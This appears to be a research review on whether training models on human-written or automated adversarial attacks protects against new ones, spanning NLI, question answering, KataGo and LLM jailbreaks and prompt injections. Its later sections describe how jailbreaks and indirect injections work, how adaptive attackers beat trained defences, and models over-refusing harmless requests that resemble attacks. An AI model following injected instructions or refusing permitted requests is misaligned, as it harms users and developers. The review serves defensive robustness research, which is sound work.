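In the most successful settings of *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues found that people using a program that suggested questions worked more than 30% faster than unaided attackers and fooled a question-answering model more than five times as often. The model had already been trained on unaided attackers' questions. Like Redwood's classifier, it was hard for unaided attackers to fool but much more vulnerable to people with software. But nobody tested the assisted writers against a copy without that training, so it isn't clear how much the training helped against them.

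In the same experiment, models trained on the assisted writers' questions did better across a range of question-answering tests than models trained on unaided writers' questions. This is evidence that training on tool-assisted attacks can also improve performance on other kinds of questions. The program proposed new questions instead of rewording old ones, which may have made the data more varied than Redwood's rewrites.

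In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used Redwood's data to test whether a classifier could become more robust to human-written attacks without training on any. They trained the same kind of DeBERTa model on the ordinary injury snippets. During training, an algorithm made small changes to the model's internal activations, choosing those that most increased its errors. For comparison, they also changed the numerical codes that represent the input words, which is closer to conventional adversarial training.

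On the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written, changing the internal activations worked slightly better, by 1.1% on a measure that combines robustness with accuracy on ordinary text, though not at every balance between the two. Casper and colleagues did not include a classifier trained on the written attacks, so their results cannot show whether paying people to write them was worthwhile. The contractors had also aimed these attacks at Redwood's own classifiers two years earlier. An attacker using the tool directly against the new models might have found failures that these attacks miss.

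## Human-written attacks and automated attacks tested against each other

Unlike attacks made with Redwood's software, automated attacks don't need a person to write each one. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested human-written and automated attacks on the same classifier. Training on human attacks gave no measurable protection against a program that swaps words, and training on that program's output did not help against later human attacks. Training on generated imitations of the human attacks did help against later human ones. The word-swapping results are weaker evidence than they look, because about half of the program's examples were mislabeled.

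### How programs and people change a text

TextFooler, the program in the main comparison, finds the words that most affect a classifier's answer and replaces them with words of similar meaning. It turned "None of the soldiers agreed with the names given to the camp" into "None of the soldiers countersigned with the names gave to the campground." A crowdworker attacking an NLI model would more likely write a new sentence that relates to the passage in a misleading way.

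Programs also make many more attempts than people. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people and four programs replaced words in the same texts under similar rules. People fooled the classifier in about 50% of cases, while TextFooler, one of the programs, fooled it in up to 93%. People needed 10.9 queries to the model on average, while some of the programs needed thousands. The human and automated examples were about equally natural and grammatical, so the programs' higher success rate probably came from the extra queries.

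People and programs misspell words differently when they attack a classifier. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) searched real comments for misspellings of offensive words generated by TextBugger, a program that imitates typing errors. About half of a short list (126 of 244) were in use on Reddit, but only 7.1% of a much longer list appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. People write "democRATs", which adds a meaning, or "de-pres-sion", which keeps the sound of the word. Training data containing one kind of misspelling would therefore include few examples of the other.

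### From human attacks to word substitution

Sinha and colleagues started with BERT-Large trained on SNLI and MNLI. They trained one version further on the 16,946 first-round examples from Adversarial NLI, and another on both the first and second rounds. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that each model got wrong.

| Test attacks | Ordinary data only | With first-round attacks | With first- and second-round attacks |
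|---|---|---|---|
| First-round human attacks | 78% | 56% | 47% |
| Second-round human attacks | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Third-round human attacks | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| TextFooler rewrites | 96% | 98% | 94% |

Training on first-round attacks cut failures on that round by 22 percentage points. The benefit shrank to 6 points on the second round and disappeared on the third, and failures on TextFooler's rewrites rose by 2 points. These figures compare results before and after the training, without a control trained on the same number of extra ordinary examples. But SNLI and MNLI already contain about 943,000 pairs, so another 17,000 of the same kind would probably have changed little.

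A classifier that guesses among three labels fails 67% of the time. After training on first-round attacks, BERT-Large was no better than guessing on the second round and worse than guessing on the third. It can do worse than guessing because the writers of those rounds kept sentences that fooled RoBERTa, and BERT shares many of RoBERTa's mistakes. The drop in failure rate from 73% to 67% may mean only that the classifier stopped relying on a misleading pattern, not that it learned to answer correctly. Only the version also trained on second-round attacks beat guessing on the third round, and its 38% accuracy was below the 42.8% that Nie and colleagues' statement-only RoBERTa reached using clues in the wording.

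The TextFooler figures depend on very few examples. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 of the rewrites by hand and found that 51 still had the right label. In one of the others, the program had changed a film's "director" into its "headmaster". The three rates in the table match 49, 50 and 48 failures out of 51, so the rise from 96% to 98% is one additional failure. Still, a classifier with a true failure rate of 90% or lower would rarely fail on 50 out of 51, so training on human attacks cannot have helped much.

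TextFooler started from first-round human attacks, so its rewrites combined two attack styles. The human attacks probably came from the training set, since Sinha and colleagues made the rewrites as training data. If so, the retrained classifier had seen the original sentences with their correct labels and still failed on nearly all the reworded versions. Sinha and colleagues did not test TextFooler on ordinary sentences, where training on human attacks might have made more difference.

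### From word substitution to human attacks

To test the reverse direction, Sinha and colleagues took the classifier trained on first-round attacks and trained it further on generated examples. BERT-Attack is another word-swapping program, which uses BERT to suggest replacements. The last two rows are for generated imitations of the human attacks.

| Further training data | Accuracy on first-round attacks (%) | On second-round attacks (%) | On third-round attacks (%) |
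|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler rewrites | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack rewrites | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Guided imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on the word-swapped examples lowered accuracy on first-round attacks by 9 to 20 points. Accuracy on the later rounds stayed below the 33% expected from guessing. Taken at face value, this means training on automated word substitution makes a classifier easier for people to fool.

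However, the TextFooler result probably has another cause. After that training, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 13% on SNLI and from 77% to 7% on MNLI. Scores so far below chance mean it had learned to give wrong answers to ordinary questions. It may have learned to reverse its earlier answers, because the original classifier had been wrong about nearly all the correctly labelled rewrites. The many wrong labels may also have contributed. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on fewer, correctly labelled rewrites, especially if they are mixed with ordinary data. Sinha and colleagues do not report ordinary accuracy or label quality for BERT-Attack, so its smaller losses are also hard to interpret.

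Their second experiment, on the hate-speech data from *Learning from the Worst*, showed no such collapse. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Training on word-swapped versions of second-round entries raised AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.78, while AUC on the two later rounds stayed the same or fell by up to 0.02. Sinha and colleagues attribute the small gain to the annotators' method, since half of the entries are minimal edits of other entries. All of these changes are small enough to be chance. Compared with the NLI result, this is better evidence that training on word substitutions adds little protection against human-written attacks, and it gives no sign of serious harm.

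### Imitating human attackers

Both imitation methods use T5, a text-generating model that is about as good at NLI as BERT-Large. Sinha and colleagues chose it so that any improvement would not come from a more capable model's knowledge.

Direct imitation trains T5 on the first-round attacks. The model learns to write the human attacker's statement from a passage and a target label. It can then produce new statements in bulk, but only 39% of those the researchers checked had the right label.

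The guided method adds a small classifier that uses T5's internal activations to steer each word towards the intended label. This raised the share of correct labels to 78%. The output mostly recombines phrases from existing attacks. For example, the method combined a sentence about population growth in Nassau County with one about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

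Training with the guided imitations raised accuracy from 32.5% to 43.4% on second-round attacks and from 29.4% to 39.9% on third-round ones. Longer training on the original attacks did not produce a similar gain. Imitating SNLI and MNLI examples by the same method brought accuracy on the later rounds only to about 34%, which suggests that the choice of examples to imitate matters. But most of Adversarial NLI uses Wikipedia passages, unlike SNLI and MNLI, so the imitated attacks also gave the classifier more training on encyclopaedic text.

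The method worked less well on hate speech. Guided imitations raised AUC by only 0.02 on each of the two later rounds, about the size of the standard error, and direct imitations did not raise it.

The training that improved results on Adversarial NLI reduced accuracy on MNLI, from 86% before any adversarial training to 77% after training on the human attacks and 66% after adding guided imitations. Nie and colleagues had avoided such losses by training on attacks and ordinary data together, whereas Sinha and colleagues trained in stages, apparently without returning to the ordinary data.

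Sinha and colleagues also conclude that about 1,000 human attacks are enough for the method to work. When T5 had learned from 1,024 attacks, its imitations raised the classifier's accuracy to about 36% on both later rounds. But the classifier had also trained on all 16,946 first-round examples, so a team with only 1,000 attacks might do worse.

Generated training data that more closely resembled human attacks was not reliably more useful. Sinha and colleagues measured the resemblance with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how similar two collections of text are. TextFooler's rewrites were more similar to second-round attacks than the direct imitations were, yet they were far less useful for training. This makes sense, because changing a few words in a human attack leaves most of the text intact but shows the classifier little about how people mislead it. Attack success and correct labelling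 did not reliably predict usefulness either. With only a handful of datasets, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The later rounds use the same attack style as the first, so the gains show only that training on imitated attacks can extend protection to other attacks in that style. Sinha and colleagues warn that such training could even reduce robustness to other methods, such as TextFooler, and they did not test the improved classifiers on TextFooler's rewrites.

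They also collected no fresh attacks, so no attacker had the chance to adapt to what the new classifiers had learned.

### Synthetic questions, edited passages and new attackers

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) had already tested whether training on imitated human attacks protects a question-answering model against new attackers. It builds on the human-written questions from *Beat the AI*. A program picks possible answers in a Wikipedia passage, and a text-generating model trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions writes a question for each. Six question-answering models then try to answer each question. The program keeps the intended answer if at least five of them agree with it. Otherwise it adopts an answer that at least two of them share, or discards the question if no two agree.

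The researchers trained one RoBERTa model on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus 30,000 human-written adversarial questions. They trained a third on 314,811 synthetic questions first, then on the same human-written data as the second. They tested all three with CheckList, a collection of tests that programs generate from templates or by editing existing questions and passages. A model fails an editing test if its answer changes when it should not.

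The researchers also randomly assigned new crowdworkers to attack the models and paid them a $0.50 bonus for each valid question that a model got wrong. The last row of the table shows their success rate, averaged over writers so that prolific ones did not dominate.

| Test | SQuAD only | With human attacks | With human attacks and synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence added to the passage | 14.9% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
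| Typing error in the question | 12.5% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Person's name changed throughout | 9.1% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Place name changed throughout | 15.0% | 14.6% | 8.2% |
| Questions from new human attackers | 20.7% | 17.6% | 8.8% |

Training on human-written attacks made almost no difference to how often automated edits fooled the models. In one failure, adding an unrelated sentence about the weight of some digits changed a model's answer to a question about the Rhine. But the training helped a great deal on some of the template tests. The failure rate fell from 85.9% to 0.3% on questions containing "not", and from 67.2% to almost zero on questions about which of two events came last. Nie and colleagues' stress tests had shown a similar split, with gains on numerical reasoning and antonyms but none on irrelevant phrases. Training on human-written attacks seems to teach certain skills that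 carry over to machine-made tests, without making models much more robust to automated edits.

Adding synthetic questions roughly halved the failures in every row. The pipeline inserts no random sentences or typing errors, so the improvement looks broad, but imitating attackers may not have caused it. The third model trained on more than 300,000 extra questions, with answers checked by six other models. An equal number of synthetic questions in the ordinary style might have made it just as stable, but the researchers did not run that comparison on these tests.

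Each model was trained on 87,598 synthetic questions, and the models differed only in which questions the generator had learned from. On human-written questions that had fooled RoBERTa, F1 was 22.3 when the generator had learned from SQuAD and 33.3 when it had learned from human attacks. As in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, imitating attackers helped models resist other attackers of the same kind.

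Adding the human-written data doubled F1 from 26.4 to 53.1 on the fixed set of questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Against new attackers, it lowered the failure rate only from 20.7% to 17.6%, or from 21.4% to 15.5% if every question counts equally. F1 and failure rates are not directly comparable, and new attackers also write some easy questions, but a team that looked only at the fixed set would still expect much more protection than it got.

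These random sentences are a mild distraction. The better-known attack, AddSent, from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Even the most resistant published model dropped from 79.6 to 46.6 F1. BiDAF did well on AddSent after training on its sentences, but *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that its F1 fell by more than 30% on a slightly different version, which used different false answers and put the extra sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end. BiDAF had apparently learned where the distracting sentence would be and what it would look like. Training on automated attacks can therefore transfer poorly, as training on human-written ones can, even when the new attack is only a small change from the old one.

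Training on one kind of automated attack can also give little protection against another. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tested models trained with small adversarial changes to their word embeddings. The models scored higher on ordinary questions but gained little robustness to AddSent.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), new attackers succeeded on 36% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and on 12% against a retrained version.

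### Go programs and newly trained opponents

In Go, an attack works if it wins the game, so the labelling problems in the language studies do not arise. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo plays far better than any person, but an earlier team had trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games by getting it to surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own stones. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring until it is too late to save the stones. A human amateur can easily avoid the loss by capturing the small group first.

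KataGo normally learns by playing against itself. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began using positions that show this "cyclic" attack as starting points for some of those games. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wu selected positions from the automated attacker's games, then spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand. Go players later contributed other versions of the attack that they had found.

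The original attacker then stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved program, giving them unlimited practice games against a frozen copy of it. The table shows how often the new attackers won. "Search" is the number of steps KataGo spends looking ahead before each move, and at 64 it already plays at a superhuman level.

| Version of KataGo | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
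|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, is a fully unseen attack style, because no training position contained anything like it. The cyclic attacks are more surprising because they exploit the same weakness that the training positions illustrated, with a ring of a different shape or size. The training protected KataGo against one opponent's way of exploiting that weakness but left much of the weakness in place.

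New attacks also took little compute. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo started from an older attacker and needed about 290 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 GPU-days used to train KataGo.

Only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games started from the special positions, which may have been too few. Tseng and colleagues tested a much larger share by training their own version over nine rounds, with 18% of its games against the latest automated attacker. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. The next attacker still won 59% of games when the final version searched with 4,096 visits per move, and 42% at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training did give some protection when KataGo searched more.

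That separate attacker also used a ring, even though it started from an early version that did not. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the study, KataGo's developer argued that such variants are all still cyclic attacks and that their differences matter little. On that view, nine rounds of training failed to remove one weakness, which an amateur can learn to recognise.

The Go result does not carry over directly to human-written text. Wu built the positions around one known attack, whereas paid writers look for many kinds of weakness, and few attackers could practise against a language model as freely as the Go attacker practised against the program. But the result clearly shows that training can work perfectly against a fixed attacker and fail when the attacker can adapt. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against fixed attacks takes little computing, and they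 suggest that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program fully. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

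## Jailbreaks and prompt injections against large language models

Training a language model on known attacks can almost eliminate its failures on those attacks, much as KataGo learned to beat the opponents it had trained against, but protection against unseen styles varies widely. A detector trained on human-written jailbreaks caught 10% to 14% of successful automated ones, while another defence trained on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98% of attacks across several families. Most defences trained on fixed sets of attacks have failed when attackers adapted to them. The most robust recent models learned from automated attackers that kept improving, so their results provide little evidence about human-written data.

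### How attacks become training data

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a crime. A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the rules set by the company running the service. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task for someone else.

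Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. Human red-teaming is a form of adversarial data collection, but many human-written jailbreaks come from ordinary users who trade them on forums without pay.

Developers can train a model on these prompts in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each attack with the desired response, usually a refusal, and train the model to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, they supply only the attack. The model writes its own responses, and a program or another model rewards the good ones. For an injection, a good response ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. Developers can also use attacks to train a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs, as Redwood Research did with its injury classifier.

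A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a low attack success rate means little unless the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests is also reported.

### Later jailbreaks against an earlier detector

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector trained on early human-written jailbreaks would recognise later ones. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and fine-tuned a small language model on the first month's prompts to tell the two apart. With the detector set to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

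That rise probably understates how hard new jailbreaks were to detect. About 3,000 of the prompts came from 76 templates that people had posted and voted on at one website. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day according to popularity and filled each with a different harmful request, so a template from the training month could appear again in December. If the detector still caught the old templates, it must have missed more than 5.5% of the new ones. The size of the rise is uncertain because the confidence interval for the detector's average over the whole period extended two percentage points either way.

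Weekly retraining raised the average detection rate for these jailbreaks from 95.8% to 99.7%. The detector did equally well when it labelled the new prompts itself, because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels.

The retrained detector still missed most automated attacks. Piet and colleagues generated 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreaks, and 1,200 with GCG, which searches for a string of often meaningless text to add to a request. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a language model, the detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG ones. Training on human-written jailbreaks can therefore have added at most 10 percentage points to the detection rate for AutoDAN and 14 to the rate for GCG.

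The GCG result also suggests that the detector had learned the phrasing of the human-written templates. GCG does not disguise the harmful request, and every jailbreak in the training data also contained one, so a detector that had learned to recognize such requests should have caught most of the GCG prompts.

When a model's answer seems harmful, a second method in the same study puts other harmful requests into the same prompt and checks whether they also succeed. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts without training on any jailbreaks, but it did worse than the detector on human-written jailbreaks.

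### Training on some families and testing on others

Researchers can also hold out whole families of jailbreaks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same general instructions with different safety data added. One mixture combined existing public datasets, including records of human red-teaming and DAN, a collection of jailbreaks people had shared online.

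The others came from WildJailbreak, the researchers' own dataset. The researchers extracted jailbreak tactics from the chat logs of real users who had not been asked to attack anything, then had language models combine several tactics in each new prompt. WildJailbreak also contains plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

| Safety data added | DAN jailbreaks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
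|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Public datasets, including DAN | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests only | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All of WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on the public datasets cut failures on DAN by 39 points but failures on the unseen WildJailbreak attacks by only 3. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the public datasets were weak partly because their model responses had been chosen as the better of two and so were not necessarily good. This could have limited the overall benefit, but it doesn't explain why the gain was so much larger on the familiar DAN jailbreaks.

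Training on all of WildJailbreak protected the model against DAN better than training on DAN itself did. DAN was not entirely unseen, because the chat logs probably contained similar prompts. The researchers also added 200,000 examples. Even so, a broad collection of tactics seems to have been more useful than examples from DAN.

Training on plain requests alone reduced failures on the WildJailbreak attacks by 13.5 points, about four times as much as training on the public datasets did. Models can therefore gain some protection against jailbreaks by learning which requests to refuse, even with no jailbreaks in the training data.

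*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects a few of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another, and learns how strongly to scale them. The researchers trained it separately on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, keeping all other settings the same.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks that got through | Harmless requests refused in the over-refusal test |
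|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.56% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 1.68% | 11.12% |
| GCG attacks | 2.82% | 11.44% |
| All three | 3.42% | 10.08% |

Training on human-written jailbreaks gave an average failure rate 1.9 points lower than training on plain requests. That average includes attacks of the kind used in training, so the gain on unseen families may have been smaller. Training on all three kinds of data worked less well than training on human-written jailbreaks alone, which suggests that differences of this size may not be meaningful. The defence generalised well even without jailbreaks in its training data.

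This result looks very different from that of the detector that missed most automated attacks. One possible reason is that scaling a few attention heads leaves little room to memorise the wording of particular jailbreaks, while fine-tuning a detector on templates makes that easy. Another is that the two defences had different goals. The detector learned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, and a plain harmful request with odd text attached may not have looked much like a jailbreak. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same data, so either explanation could be wrong.

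Robustness transfers much more easily to new versions of a known attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated a developer who sees one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, then used these to fine-tune a classifier that screens incoming prompts. Relative to the original rate, attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions.

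The imitations accounted for much of the benefit. With only the original examples, the two kinds of attack succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Sinha and colleagues had also found that generated imitations of human attacks helped a classifier resist later attacks in the same style. But Peng and colleagues only altered strategies the classifier had already seen, for example by using a different code to disguise a request, rather than holding out a whole strategy. Most of the six strategies were also automated or partly automated.

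### Refusals of harmless requests

The WildJailbreak results show that attack success alone can be misleading. The model trained only on harmful requests failed on 0.2% of attacks, the best result in the first table, but it also refused 54.4% of 250 harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced those refusals to 1.6%, while attack success rose only to 1.7%. Much of the first model's apparent robustness must have come from refusing anything that looked like an attack, the same shortcut that dmz suspected in Redwood's injury classifier.

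XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, would barely have detected the problem. The model trained only on harmful requests refused 10.0% of its harmless but unsafe-sounding questions, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on everything. To detect it, researchers need harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks, which many evaluations lack.

In *IH-Challenge*, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini an order of authority, in which the system's instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text returned by software tools. In a typical training task, a high-ranking message set a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and an automated attacker wrote a lower-ranking message to try to make the model break it. A short program then checked whether the model had followed the rule. One group of tasks instead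 used harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them.

When the researchers left out those harmless tasks, resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A team that tested only resistance to attacks would therefore have chosen the less helpful model. Even with the harmless tasks included, training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

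Comparing defences at the same refusal rate is another way to deal with this trade-off. Peng and colleagues set their retrained classifier's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, and found only a minimal increase in refusals on ordinary user queries. Piet and colleagues compared their detectors at a fixed rate of false alarms. In the last month of their data, allowing one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts instead of one per thousand reduced the untouched detector's misses from 5.5% to 2.5%. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms could thus remove more than half of its apparent decline without any new training.

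### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attacks that were not tailored to the finished defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

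Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses software tools for tasks such as travel and office work. An automated search that repeatedly rewrote its most promising attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ, another injection defence, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.

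Separate detectors trained on known attacks did little better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace messages, so a detector could not have blocked them without also blocking many legitimate messages.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended models for $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset used to compare people with the automated search, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison was uneven, since hundreds of people were competing with one program, but it shows that a defense that survives an automated attack, even an adaptive one, can still fail against people.

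The researchers conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, citing earlier work on image classifiers in which meaningful robustness came only from generating new attacks against the model during training. Their results are strong evidence that the three trained defences were not secure, but weaker evidence about human-written training data, because those defences were trained on examples produced by simple rules and optimisation programs.

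They also leave open whether training made attacks take more time or computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and many tries to test whether each defence could be broken at all. For the three trained defences, they report no matching attack on the same model without the training. If attacks on both versions eventually succeed almost every time, comparing success rates would not show even a tenfold slowdown, so it would have missed the doubling of attack time that Redwood found.

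The human test in *IH-Challenge* measured attackers' effort as well as their success. The researchers hired 127 people to attack the original and retrained versions of GPT-5-Mini, usually with a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. Their success rate fell from 36% against the original to 12% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the latter, 52 on average instead of 33. Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Retraining therefore made the model considerably harder for people to attack, though still far from secure.

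In *IH-Challenge*, robustness transferred from automated attacks to human ones, whereas a team buying human-written data would hope for transfer in the opposite direction. The transfer was much better than what Sinha and colleagues found from word-swapping programs. The automated attacker in *IH-Challenge* wrote whole messages, tried them on the current model and revised them, so it worked much more like a person than those programs did. The human attackers also targeted the same 19 types of task that the model had trained on, so only the attackers and their methods were new.

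The same study supports the warning about adaptive attackers. When the researchers trained a new automated attacker against the finished model, its success rate started low and climbed steadily. A second model that checked each answer slowed the attacker's progress and reduced human attackers' success rate from 12% to 7%.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

If a fixed set of attacks is the problem, one solution is to keep changing the attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea on four small language models. They trained an automated attacker to find prompts that drew harmful answers, and periodically retrained the target model to refuse the prompts found so far. The attacker then started again and had to find other weaknesses. For comparison, they trained a similar attacker against a target that was never retrained.

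They then took 1,024 prompts from each attacker and fine-tuned separate copies of the target models to refuse each set. Models trained on the fixed-target prompts still failed on about 31% of the changing-target prompts, while models trained on the changing-target prompts failed on only 0.07% of the fixed-target ones. Transfer between two attack styles can therefore be almost complete in one direction and much weaker in the other. This is probably because the fixed-target prompts were concentrated in a few categories of harm, while the changing target forced the other attacker to try new ones.

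Updating the target had a much smaller effect in the twenty-round study with human writers. People may vary their attacks anyway, while an automated attacker rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever works. But part of the result in *Active Attacks* could be due to over-refusal. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of refusals, and Yun and colleagues checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which would not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

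OpenAI applied a related method on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that datasets of attacks from human red-teamers, prompted language models and real users are limited in size, so models can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. (The first author also led the twenty-round study.) The paper does not test this claim directly, because none of its models was trained on human-written attacks alone. The best support comes from the detector that missed automated attacks and from the public datasets that helped mainly against DAN.

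GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. It trained against several defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. GPT-Red could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

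A smaller experiment isolated the effect of letting the attacker learn by training defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts, and one that trained alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to held-out direct injections. All the attackers were automated, but the result is consistent with the view that attacks need to change as the defender improves.

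OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks along with the model's usual tasks. The table summarises three kinds of indirect prompt injection test.

| Test attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unfamiliar datasets and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red | The scenarios, taken from a 2025 public challenge | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
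| Replayed attacks by people in the same challenge | The human attackers and the scenarios | Resisted all of them, after a check found one grading error |

The first row reports the hardest test, partly by design. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded against a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and kept the rest for testing. They also withheld from training one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. Resistance above 50% shows that the training generalised to harder attacks and new settings, although nearly half of the attacks may still have worked in the worst of these tests.

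In the second row, GPT-5.6 faced new scenarios, but it had already trained on attacks from the same attacker, GPT-Red. The result is therefore closer to a test against new attacks from a familiar attacker than to a test against an unseen attack style. It is still better evidence than a test that reused old attacks, because GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6. The low success rate is also impressive given that GPT-Red had found more working attacks than the human competitors when both attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in these scenarios.

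The perfect score on human attacks is the result most relevant to transfer, but also the easiest to overrate. People wrote those attacks in late 2025 against the models available then, so they could not see GPT-5.6's answers or revise attempts that failed. In the question-answering experiments, training had also produced much larger gains on a fixed set of old attacks than against new human attackers. Replaying known attacks helps a developer confirm that they no longer work, but it reveals little about how long a motivated person would need to find one that does.

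The comparison also can't show how much GPT-Red contributed. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in its general ability and other training, and OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. Resistance to direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Training on GPT-Red's attacks probably explains much of that increase, because it is so large and GPT-Red is known to use this kind of attack. But a more capable model might have resisted many of the human attacks without that training.

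Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. Researchers could test which source of training data protects better against these by training one copy of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's attacks and another with equally many human-written attacks, then having people red-team both copies afresh.

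## General competence or resistance to the collected attacks

A model that fails less often on new attacks after training may have become better at its task, or it may only have learned to handle the kinds of attack in its training data. Researchers have several tests for distinguishing these explanations, but a narrow improvement can pass any one of them. The results for Adversarial NLI mostly fit a middle explanation, in which the model learns only some of the skills the task requires. For jailbreaks, studies of models' internal activations give evidence for both general and narrow improvement.

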